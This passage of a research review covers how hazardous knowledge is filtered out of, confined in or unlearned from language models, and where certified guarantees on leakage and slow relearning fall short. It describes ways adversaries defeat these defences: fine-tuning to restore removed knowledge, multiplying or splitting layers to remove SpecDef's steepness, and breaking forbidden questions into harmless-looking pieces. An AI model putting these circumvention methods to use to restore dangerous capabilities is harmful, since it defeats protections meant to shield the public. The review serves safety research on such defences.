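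In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the answer depended on the method. As the models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. It rose from 0.16 million to 0.23 million for token filtering, and from 0.39 million to 2.09 million for suppression.

An adversary cares more about how much money it takes to recover a capability than about what share of pretraining that represents. The computing cost rose with model size for every kind of filtering, if only because a larger model needs more computation per token. But none of these comparisons goes beyond 3 billion parameters, and the trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

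### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters always let some hazardous text through. Developers can catch a larger share of it, but only by deleting more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Their alternative, selective gradient masking, lets the model learn the hazardous subject but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. It works as follows:

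1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. A classifier sorts the training data into hazardous, harmless and uncertain.
3. When the model trains on a hazardous example, the program uses the whole network to make the prediction and calculates the gradient as usual. It then sets the gradient to zero for all the ordinary weights, so only the reserved weights change.
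4. When the model trains on a harmless example, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the ordinary weights learn to work without them.
5. Uncertain examples get ordinary training, which can change any weight.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling errors because hazardous knowledge tends to collect in the reserved weights. Once these weights have specialised in the hazardous subject, they respond most strongly to it, so even an unlabelled hazardous example mostly changes them. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

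To measure how much still leaks into the ordinary weights, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove their ability in Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the reserved weights were removed, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of what the labels had missed. A filter with the same errors would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

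The researchers then used their method, selective gradient masking, to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a narrow filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a broad one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter but less than the narrow one. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by as much as a 5% to 6% cut in compute would.

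Fine-tuning on biology articles restored the knowledge after 13 million tokens with RMU, 85 million with the narrow filter, and 92 million with either the broad filter or selective gradient masking. The whole dataset contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an adversary needed well over half that amount to undo filtering or masking, a much larger share than Glarou and Jaggi found. Here the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of text as the attack used, so the filtered models couldn't catch up just by learning a new style.

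Some of the resistance may come from the model being weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a narrowly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, and the two recovered at a similar rate. They also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when the prompt contains the missing information.

### Several versions from one training run

Deleting the reserved weights is optional, so one training run can produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network, next to a large core that is always active.

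When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both the core and the virology module. The program always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. Updating the core more often helps the full model learn virology, but leaves more virology knowledge in the core after the developer removes the module. During general training, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

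Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored each model against an ordinary one. A score of 1 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.6 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

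With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering. GRAM needs one training run to produce a general model and four versions that each know one special subject, while filtering would need five. A simpler method, which pretrains on general text only and then trains a small set of additional weights for each subject, did equally well in this setting. But its performance dropped when the researchers switched on several sets at once, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined freely.

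GRAM had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives (lower is better). But the model still predicted hazardous text as well as an ordinary model does more than halfway through training.

GRAM reduced general ability only slightly. In a test on synthetic stories, it scored 0.94 on the general material, compared with 0.96 for filtering. The loss in neighbouring subjects is less certain, because the score for general text averages over web pages, code and scientific papers, so ordinary biology could get worse without changing the average much. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily.

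They also found that GRAM and filtering both removed more as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that the removed subjects became harder to recover. But every attack used about 500,000 tokens regardless of model size, which represents an adversary with very little data. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover part of the ability.

Selective gradient masking and GRAM both require training a model from the beginning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models that consist of many "experts", sections of the network that each handle only some of the tokens. Its method, REX, adds new experts and trains them on hazardous text, while training the original experts on general text without the new ones. It then removes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to remove some of the remaining hazardous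 knowledge. On one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best rival method. But REX puts the removable experts back for this fine-tuning and cuts them out again before release. So a developer can keep improving such a model without restoring much of the hazardous knowledge. This test doesn't cover an adversary, who would fine-tune the public version on hazardous text and have no reason to remove anything afterwards.

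## What has been proved about removing knowledge from a model?

A filter removes only the material that the developer identifies before pretraining. A developer who later finds hazardous documents in the training data can retrain the model without them, but this takes about as much compute as the original training. Researchers have looked for methods that use less compute and provably remove the influence of training data. Others have proved limits on what a hosted model can reveal to its users.

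| Guarantee | What it protects | Against whom | How protection is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified unlearning | Listed training records | Anyone with the altered weights | ε and δ, relative to training without the records |
| Distributional unlearning | A category of data | No particular adversary | Statistical distance between the edited data and the category |
| Limits on answers | Answers to forbidden questions | Someone who asks up to k questions | Average gain in confidence |
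| Capability gating | A subject, for chosen users | Someone with a restricted account | Average test score |

Only certified unlearning covers an adversary who holds the weights, and it protects records, not abilities.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning adapts the definition of differential privacy. A developer trains a model on some data, then runs a procedure to remove the influence of certain records. The procedure is certified if, for every set S of possible models,

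Pr[altered model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The reference model never trained on the deleted records. As with differential privacy, the bound survives prompting, fine-tuning and anything else an adversary does to the altered weights.

The bound doesn't cover an adversary who also has the original model. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) cites attacks that recover information about the data by comparing the model before and after a deletion. A developer who wants to publish the weights would therefore have to do the unlearning first.

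Some researchers use a model retrained from scratch without the deleted records as the reference model. Others also run the unlearning procedure on that model. The second comparison is often easier to prove, but Dolgova and Stich (2026) note in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the guarantee "certifies indistinguishability, but not high utility". For example, a procedure that replaced every weight with a random number would have an ε of 0, but both models would be useless.

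Many certified methods require a convex loss, where training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Under suitable conditions, removing a few training records moves that best solution only slightly. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the survey *SoK* (2026) concludes that these methods scale poorly to such networks.

### Noisy fine-tuning

The simplest method that works for any network is to limit the Euclidean norm of the weight vector to C₀, then add enough Gaussian noise to hide where the weights started. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 × C₀ on every weight, which would destroy the model.

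Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, spread the noise over many steps instead:

1. The program scales the weights down if their total length exceeds C₀.
2. It computes a gradient on the retained data only and clips it to length C₁.
3. It adjusts the weights using this gradient and a learning rate γ. It may also shrink all the weights slightly.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to every weight, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken T noisy steps.
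5. It fine-tunes the model normally on the retained data to restore accuracy.

To see why this works, imagine one model trained with the deleted records and one trained without them. After step 1 they are at most 2C₀ apart, and each gradient can push them at most another 2γC₁ apart. The noise has to hide this whole difference, but it can hide a little at each step. An observer's evidence grows with the square of the difference, so splitting a fixed difference into T equal parts leaves only 1/T as much evidence in total. If the program doesn't shrink the weights, it is enough for the noise to have variance

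σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

This is smallest when T = C₀/(γC₁). With more steps than that, the gradients add more difference than the extra steps help to hide.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the training data at ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, the noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but it recovered during ordinary fine-tuning. The model took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, while retraining from scratch took 18 passes.

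The method did much worse on a larger image model. Dolgova and Stich found that the model's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it.

The proof covers any two starting points within the limit C₀, including a model that has never been trained. At ε = 1, if the procedure fails to produce an accurate model 10% of the time when it starts from the trained model, it can fail at most about 27% of the time when it starts from an untrained one. So if the procedure reliably produced accurate models faster than retraining, it would also be a faster way to train from scratch. The guarantee therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the original training, including what the developer wanted to keep.

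This also casts doubt on the savings in the CIFAR-10 test. Koloskova and colleagues think the model recovered quickly because it still held useful information. But with the settings they report for one run, every noisy step halved the existing weights, so 30 steps shrank the original values to about a billionth of their size. The procedure may instead have produced a better starting point for training than the usual random weights.

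### The 2026 remedy and its weaker certificate

Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the model less at each step while keeping the same total ε and δ. They also replace the limit C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which is usually much smaller.

In one test, a whole class of images was removed from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The altered model recognised none of the deleted images and scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model.

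The certificate now depends on the estimated distance being right. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair including the deletion and the other not. Ten pairs can't rule out a larger distance in even one case in a hundred, and the tests used a δ of one in 100,000. The estimate also takes more compute than retraining once, so it saves compute only if the developer can reuse it for many similar deletions. Nobody could afford ten pairs of pretraining runs for a large language model.

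Certificates seem to make a practical difference. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) attacked several methods to find lower bounds on their ε. The bounds were very small for certified methods but often in the tens or higher for methods without a guarantee.

### Why unlearning can need less noise than differential privacy

A model trained with differential privacy already has an unlearning guarantee for any single record, so the developer can delete the record without changing the model. For many records, the group bound requires noise that grows at least in proportion to their number. Koloskova and colleagues compared differential privacy with noisy fine-tuning on classifiers built on a publicly pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of image, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes through the data, compared with 34 for retraining. The differentially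 private model never got above 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) attribute the difference to when each guarantee applies. Differential privacy has to protect every record in every possible dataset before anyone knows which records matter. Unlearning happens after training, when the developer knows the model, the data and the records to delete, so the developer can add only as much noise as those records require. In their tests on a set of indoor photographs, this amount varied about tenfold between records.

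The guarantee covers a single deletion request but not automatically a series of them, and the amount of noise can itself reveal something about the deleted record. The proofs apply to smooth convex losses when training involves no randomness, and to ridge regression, a simple statistical model, when training is noisy, but neither case includes language models.

Heinzler and colleagues give another reason why less noise can be enough. Unlearning has to hide the data the developer removed, but not the data that remains. Suppose an office publishes the median of a set of salaries between 0 and 1 million. In the worst possible dataset, one extra salary can move the median by 500,000, so differential privacy requires enough noise to hide a change that large. Now suppose the retained salaries have a median of 30,000, with the nearest values at 29,900 and 30,100. Then one deleted salary can have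 moved the median by at most 50. For unlearning, the office can add only enough noise to hide that smaller change, because the retained salaries are the same in both of the cases being compared. Under differential privacy, the retained salaries need protection too, and the amount of noise might reveal something about them.

### A retrained model may still have the capability

At best, certified unlearning produces a model like one that never trained on the deleted records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling this "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. For example, suppose a developer deletes two pictures of circles and one of a star. If the remaining training data contains many circles but few stars, a model retrained on it will still recognise the deleted circles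 but may fail on the star.

Experiments also show that a model can give correct answers about data left out of its training. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), models retrained without certain images still classified about 38% of them correctly on CIFAR-100, and 63% on another dataset. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a language model correctly answered many questions left out of its fine-tuning data, probably because the remaining questions were similar.

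Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a stronger definition, in which the altered model must be indistinguishable from one trained without any example of the unwanted behaviour. The developer may have only a few of these examples, so the procedure has to generalise to the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues don't offer a method that provably does this. A few examples also don't determine exactly what to remove. Three papers on growing a virus, for instance, could be examples of virology, laboratory methods or biological weapons.

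If the developer can list every example, both definitions lead to the same model. Even a perfect certificate would then protect no better than filtering out the same documents. An adversary with suitable data can undo that filtering with little effort.

### Removing a category of data

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, treat a category such as toxic comments as a probability distribution and ask which examples a developer has to delete to remove its influence. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is how much worse, on average, someone predicts data from P if they believe it comes from Q. The edited data must satisfy two conditions:

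removal: KL(unwanted‖edited) ≥ α

preservation: KL(wanted‖edited) ≤ β

A larger α means more thorough removal, and a smaller β means less damage to the data the developer wants to keep.

In the simplest case, each example is a single number. Suppose unwanted examples follow a bell curve centred at 2 and wanted ones follow one centred at 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres. If the edited data is centred at m, α can be as high as (2 − m)²/2 and β as low as m²/2.

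At m = 0, the edited data matches the wanted data, with α = 2 and β = 0. To get a larger α, the developer has to move the centre past that of the wanted data. At m = −1, for example, α is 4.5 but β is 0.5. In general, if D is the divergence between the unwanted and wanted data, the lowest possible β for any α ≥ D is (√α − √D)².

Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each kind, and the developer fits a single bell curve to the examples left after deletion. "Selective" means deleting the unwanted examples farthest from the centre of the wanted data. The table ignores sampling error.

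| Unwanted examples deleted | Random: α, β | Selective: α, β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.89, 0.22 | 1.28, 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.65, 0.02 | 1.95, below 0.001 |
| All | 2.00, 0 | 2.00, 0 |

Allouah and colleagues derive general bounds on how many of n unwanted examples must be deleted, for α between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, random deletion has to remove n × (1 − √(1 − α)) examples, and selective deletion n × (1 − (1 − α)^¼). For α = 0.75, that is 50% of the examples at random or 29% selectively. By the same formulas, deleting half the examples selectively has the same effect as deleting three quarters of them at random. These figures aren't exact because the constants are missing.

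Selective deletion had a smaller advantage on real text. Random deletion had to remove all of one group of toxic comments to halve a classifier's success at detecting them, while selective deletion had to remove 85%. For pictures of cats, the figures were 80% and 50%. Selective deletion also leaves the unwanted examples that most resemble the wanted ones. In a collection of biology papers, these would probably be the papers with both harmless and dangerous uses.

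These distances are only weakly linked to what a model can do. Allouah and colleagues prove that a model trained on the edited data has a loss on the unwanted data at least α − d above the best possible, where d is the part of the divergence that comes from the questions alone. The bound is useful if the unwanted data gives different answers to the same questions. But hazardous biology differs from harmless biology mostly in the questions it covers, and a given question has the same correct answer in both, so d is close to α and the guaranteed extra loss is close to zero. The bound also doesn't cover an adversary who fine-tunes the model on new material.

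*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) measures how different edited data is from other data by the false alarms and misses of a statistical test, instead of by KL divergence. For removal, edited data must be at least as easy to tell from unwanted data as two standard bell curves whose centres are a chosen distance apart. For preservation, it must be at least as hard to tell from wanted data as two such curves with centres a smaller distance apart. When the centres are 2 apart, a tester who sees one example can keep both error rates at 16%.

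Data that meets these conditions also meets the KL conditions at corresponding levels of α and β. Pandey and Kulkarni extend the theory to several other families of distributions, and show that random and selective deletion achieve less than an ideal edit could. In the example above, an ideal edit could put the centre at −1, but random deletion always leaves it between 0 and 2. Their proofs don't cover language models, whose training text is far more complicated than these distributions.

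### Limits on what answers reveal

A provider that keeps the weights private can limit what users learn from the model without removing the knowledge. One way is to measure how often forbidden material gets through. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators and adds a margin for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that check the images. Its formula for sampling error requires about 23,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. The result is an average over the kind of prompts tested, so an adversary could still succeed by finding one unusual prompt that always works.

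Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, consider an adversary who breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combines the answers. They measure leakage by the adversary's confidence in a forbidden answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = confidence after × ln(confidence after / confidence before)

If the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a four-option question rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 1.15. Becoming more confident in a harmless answer doesn't count. A provider satisfies the (k, ε) guarantee if average leakage stays below ε for any k questions and for every adversary whose initial beliefs are in a stated range.

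They propose a mechanism based on randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions:

1. The provider works out L, the highest average leakage that any single reply could cause.
2. For each question, the provider returns the model's reply with probability t = ε/L, or always if ε is larger than L.
3. Otherwise, the provider returns an empty reply.

An empty reply leaks nothing, because the chance of getting one doesn't depend on the question. The average leakage per question is therefore at most t × L = ε.

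The model's average usefulness to harmless users also falls to a fraction t of what it was. Suppose L is 1.15 and the provider wants to limit the total leakage to at most a tenth of that. For a single question, t is 0.1. For 100 questions, each can leak only a hundredth as much, so t is 0.001 and users get one real reply in a thousand.

Even this calculation assumes that the total leakage is the sum of the leakage from each reply, which isn't always true. If one reply contains a random number and another contains a secret code plus that number, neither reply alone reveals the code, but together they reveal it completely. The theorem includes an extra term for such cases.

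Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism with their guarantee, including those that choose which replies to withhold. Roughly, if a harmless user and an adversary want to know the same thing and start with similar beliefs, the user can't learn much more about it than the adversary can. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about a virus.

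Nobody knows how to calculate L for a language model, because it depends on every possible question and every belief an adversary might start with. An adversary can also open more accounts to ask more questions than the provider allowed for. The guarantee no longer holds once the weights are public, because the provider's software makes the random choice after the model has written its reply, and users can leave out that software, just as they can leave out a filter.

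### Combining restrictions in one model

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) restrict the model's internal computation instead of its replies, with different restrictions for each user. They build on a method from Rauba and colleagues that lets a provider reduce how much of a model's capacity is active. Their version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 84 adjustable parts with ten levels each, and a part set to a lower level can use fewer of its components. A provider might weaken the model's abilities in biology for one account and in hacking for another.

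A user who should have neither hazardous biology nor hacking ability gets both restrictions, with each part of the model set to the lower of its two levels. Vanagas and colleagues prove that the model then scores no higher on hazardous biology than under the biology restriction alone, and no higher on hacking than under the hacking restriction alone. The proof assumes that lowering a level never improves the model's score on either subject.

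Tests then showed that this assumption is false. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, lowering the level of one part raised the score, by up to 4.3 percentage points. The theorem only requires the assumption to hold for the combinations used, and for those it came closer to holding. On test questions that were not used to search for settings, no combination scored more than 2.4 points above one of its component settings, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The guarantee can allow for a known increase of this size, but the size has only been measured, not proved.

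The same reasoning doesn't protect against users who share answers. They can send each question to whichever account answers it best, so the provider also has to test the setting that takes the higher level for each part. In three of the four such combinations in the main experiment, that setting was the unrestricted model.

There is no comparable guarantee for usefulness. Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its margin of preference for the right answer is above zero. Every harmless question starts with a margin of 1, and each of two restrictions lowers it by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so every answer is still right, but both together leave a margin of −0.2, so every answer is wrong. Therefore, no formula based only on how many wrong answers each restriction causes alone can limit how many they cause together.

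The effect was milder in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Each of three restrictions alone changed its score on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by at most 1.6 points, but together they lowered it by 17.1 points.

The individual restrictions were also weak, which limits the value of being able to combine them safely. On the questions kept back for testing, the unrestricted Qwen model scored 40.1 points above guessing in hazardous biology, and the biology setting removed only 3.8 of those points. The chemistry setting removed 5.3 of 22.8 points, and the hacking setting raised the hacking score by 1 point.

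These results are averages over a chosen set of questions and apply to users who can't change the weights. An adversary may need only one question on which the restriction fails. Vanagas and colleagues leave open how to turn their average guarantee into a worst-case one like differential privacy's, and they acknowledge that the restrictions don't withstand changes to the weights.

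## Can slow relearning be proved?

A developer who releases open weights would like to prove that teaching the model a dangerous skill takes at least a certain number of training steps. Nobody has proved this for a language model against an adversary who understands the defence. Researchers have tried making the weights hard to train and removing the relevant information from them, and have proved that neither is enough by itself.

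### The definition of a relearning certificate

In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues define what such a proof would have to establish. The adversary has a set of examples of the dangerous task and fine-tunes the model on them. The hitting time is the number of updates before the model's loss on those examples first falls to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a number B, calculated from the released model, for which

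B ≤ hitting time of every attack in a stated class

If three attacks in the class take 40, 900 and 5,000 updates, B can be at most 40. B is easier to prove if the class includes only one optimiser and one learning rate, but the adversary can choose others.

Experiments can only set an upper limit on B, by finding an attack that succeeds. A defence that survives a short attack may still fail against a longer one, as Zloczower and colleagues found.

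The definition counts only updates, so a developer's estimate of the total work an attack takes must also include anything the adversary does to the weights before training starts.

### A ceiling on every certificate

No certificate can guarantee that relearning will cost more than getting an equally capable model some other way. An adversary with enough money can train a model from scratch, or distil the released one by training a new model to imitate its answers. The distilled copy would have many of the original's general abilities, but its weights would lack whatever property made the original hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes adversaries who can afford either method.

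The practical limit may be much lower if another developer has released a similar model without the safeguard, because the adversary can fine-tune that one instead. A proof that the protected model withstands a million updates would then give the public little protection, although it might still matter to the protected model's developer, who is responsible for it.

### Steep curvature and small steps

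At each step of ordinary training, the program moves every weight by its gradient times the learning rate. If the loss curves steeply, a large step overshoots the lowest point. The next step overshoots even further in the other direction, and the model soon becomes useless. The adversary then has to lower the learning rate, which also slows the weights for which the loss curves gently.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is ½(100u² + v²). If the learning rate is above 0.02, u moves further from zero at every step. At a rate of 0.01, u reaches zero in one step, but v shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. If the 100 were 10,000, the corresponding rate would be 0.0001, and v would take about 23,000 steps. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 in the first case and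 10,000 in the second.

A developer can increase the curvature of the loss without changing what the model does. Suppose a model multiplies its input by b and then by a, and both are 1. If the developer changes b to 1,000 and a to 0.001, the output stays the same, but the curvature of the loss with respect to a becomes a million times as large.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* introduces SpecDef, a method that modifies a few layers of a language model. It multiplies the strongest directions in each of these layers by a large number α and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. Modifying ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds. Even with α set to a billion, scores on general tests changed by at most one point.

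Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone unlearning for hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised its score on WMDP-Bio above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef's α set to 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates tested, and its score stayed near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

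### Why steepness alone doesn't prove slowness

The proof for SpecDef shows that it makes the loss steeper, then uses standard results that link steepness to training time. Those results give a number of steps that is enough to finish training, and raising that number doesn't guarantee that training will take longer. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to earlier work on condition numbers. Other results give the number of steps that training must take, but they concern the hardest possible losses, and the loss of a particular language model may be easier.

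The model with b = 1,000 and a = 0.001 shows how this can happen. Suppose the adversary wants to double its output. The high curvature limits the learning rate to about one millionth, but a single step at that rate changes a from 0.001 to 0.002, which doubles the output. High curvature slows the adversary only if the necessary changes lie mostly in directions where the loss has low curvature.

Moderate steepness can even speed up relearning. When Rosati and colleagues used the Muon optimiser, setting α to 1,000 reduced the average time to pass 60% from 316 steps to 140 at one learning rate, although the runs varied widely. They intend SpecDef for much larger values of α, at which training breaks the model.

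Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps. The bound implies that training is slow when the condition number is large and the gradients are also small, as on a plateau. This comes closer to a certificate, but the bound depends on the gradients at every later step of the attack, which a developer can't measure before release. The proof also assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and that each step uses all the training data, and neither is true of ordinary language model fine-tuning.

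Their experiments support the idea that the gradients matter. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, an undefended Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests. Raising the condition number beforehand reduced this to 20%, flattening the loss on harmful examples reduced it to 10%, and doing both reduced it to 4%.

The combined method did much worse when the adversary trained only on harmful examples and kept going. The share of harmful answers rose from 1% after five passes through the data to 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. The defended model also lost 4.6 points on ARC-Easy. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

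### How an informed adversary removes the steepness

An adversary who notices the extra layers SpecDef adds can multiply each one by its neighbour to recover the original layers. A more elaborate version of SpecDef might hide the change, but Rosati and colleagues prove that the adversary can still remove the steepness by making the model larger.

Let M be the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input. The adversary replaces each layer with k layers that together do the same job, none of which stretches its input by more than the k-th root of M. If M is a million, each layer can be replaced with two that stretch by at most 1,000 each, or three that stretch by at most 100 each. This adds at most (k − 1) × n layers to a network with n layers, so the model's size grows in proportion to k.

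The developer can respond by increasing M, but this hardly helps. To keep every factor down to 100, the adversary needs three layers when M is a million and six when M is a trillion, so making the defence a million times stronger only doubles the size of the adversary's model.

Rosati and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. The countermeasure that works against SpecDef therefore also works against any other method that relies on unlimited curvature.

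The theorem limits how strongly each layer stretches its input, but it doesn't give the number of training steps the adversary needs. The evidence that fast learning returns therefore comes from experiments. In one, the researchers applied SpecDef to a single layer of the unlearned Llama model. Without the defence, relearning took 80 steps. With α at 100,000, one additional layer was enough for the adversary to relearn in 130 steps. With α at a billion, the adversary needed three additional layers, and relearning took only 30 steps.

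Undoing the defence took more computing resources when it covered every layer of a model with 360 million parameters. It required a model roughly 4 to 10 times as large for values of α between 100,000 and 10 million, but the average time per step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This could stop someone with one small graphics card, but not a well-funded group.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security against motivated adversaries. They still think it could prevent accidents, such as a customer removing a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for something harmless. But SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, so it would also prevent the customer from adapting the model for that harmless purpose.

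### Slowing only harmful training

A more useful defence would slow down training on dangerous material and leave other training alone. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when this is possible for a simple linear model. The model turns each input into a list of features, and the adversary trains a classifier on those features without changing the rest of the model. Zheng and colleagues call the model immunised if it meets three conditions:

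- The condition number for the harmful task is much higher than it would be if the adversary trained on the raw inputs.
- The condition number for the harmless task is no higher than on the raw inputs.
- The model still performs well on the harmless task.

Suppose there are two features. In the harmful data, the first has ten times the variance of the second, and in the harmless data, the second has ten times the variance of the first. Both tasks have a condition number of 10. If the developer multiplies the first feature by √10, its variance rises tenfold in both datasets. The condition number rises to 100 for the harmful task and falls to 1 for the harmless one.

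This works only because the two datasets vary in different ways. If the first feature had ten times the variance in both, any rescaling would change both condition numbers equally. More generally, Zheng and colleagues show that no choice of features can slow one task and speed up the other if the two datasets have the same main directions of variation in the same order. Hazardous biology probably shares many of its main features with ordinary biology, which would make it a hard case.

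The example also assumes that the adversary doesn't change the features. If they divide the first feature by 3.2 before training the classifier, the harmful task becomes as easy as it was originally. Zheng and colleagues also report success with deeper image models, but their theory doesn't cover those.

Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues returned to the problem in July 2026 with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues say this line of work gives guarantees about training speed under specified assumptions about the attack. Such a guarantee can hold for attacks that meet the assumptions without covering an adversary who breaks them.

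### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow learning

In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that an adversary may need only one training step to teach a dangerous subject to a model that contains no information about it. That is far fewer than seems reasonable to expect when the adversary has to teach the subject from the beginning.

They measure information as mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, they measure it between the deleted documents and the finished weights. For unlearning, they measure it between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions.

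Their example is a model with a single weight, f(x) = ax. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer y is the same as x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The adversary then trains it:

1. The loss is ½(ax − y)². Since y = x and x² = 1, this equals ½(a − 1)².
2. The gradient is a − 1, which is −1 when a = 0.
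3. With a learning rate of 1, the new value of a is 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1.
4. The model is now f(x) = x, which is right every time.

A certificate based only on mutual information has to give the same B to every model in which that information is zero. This model is one of them, and the adversary needs only one step, so B can't be more than 1. The same limit applies to filtering, because the developer could train other weights on harmless data and leave the weight a at zero, and the finished model would be independent of the deleted documents.

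The model learns so quickly because the input already contains the answer, and the adversary only has to connect it to the output. A language model trained without virology papers is somewhat similar, because it still has much of the general knowledge it needs to learn virology.

The example rules out only a certificate that relies solely on missing information. It doesn't mean that an adversary could teach a real language model virology in one step.

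### The same information at different speeds

Two models can contain the same information and learn at very different speeds. Suppose two models compute f(x) = abx and are trained on the same task, one starting with a = 0 and b = 1 and the other with a = b = 0. Before training, both always output 0. One step of training solves the task for the first model, but ordinary gradient descent never changes the second because both of its gradients are zero. Comparing the models' initial outputs or mutual information wouldn't reveal this difference.

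Even the model that never learns isn't secure, because the adversary can set b to 1 by hand and then train as before. A certificate therefore has to specify both which changes the adversary may make before training and which optimisers they may use.

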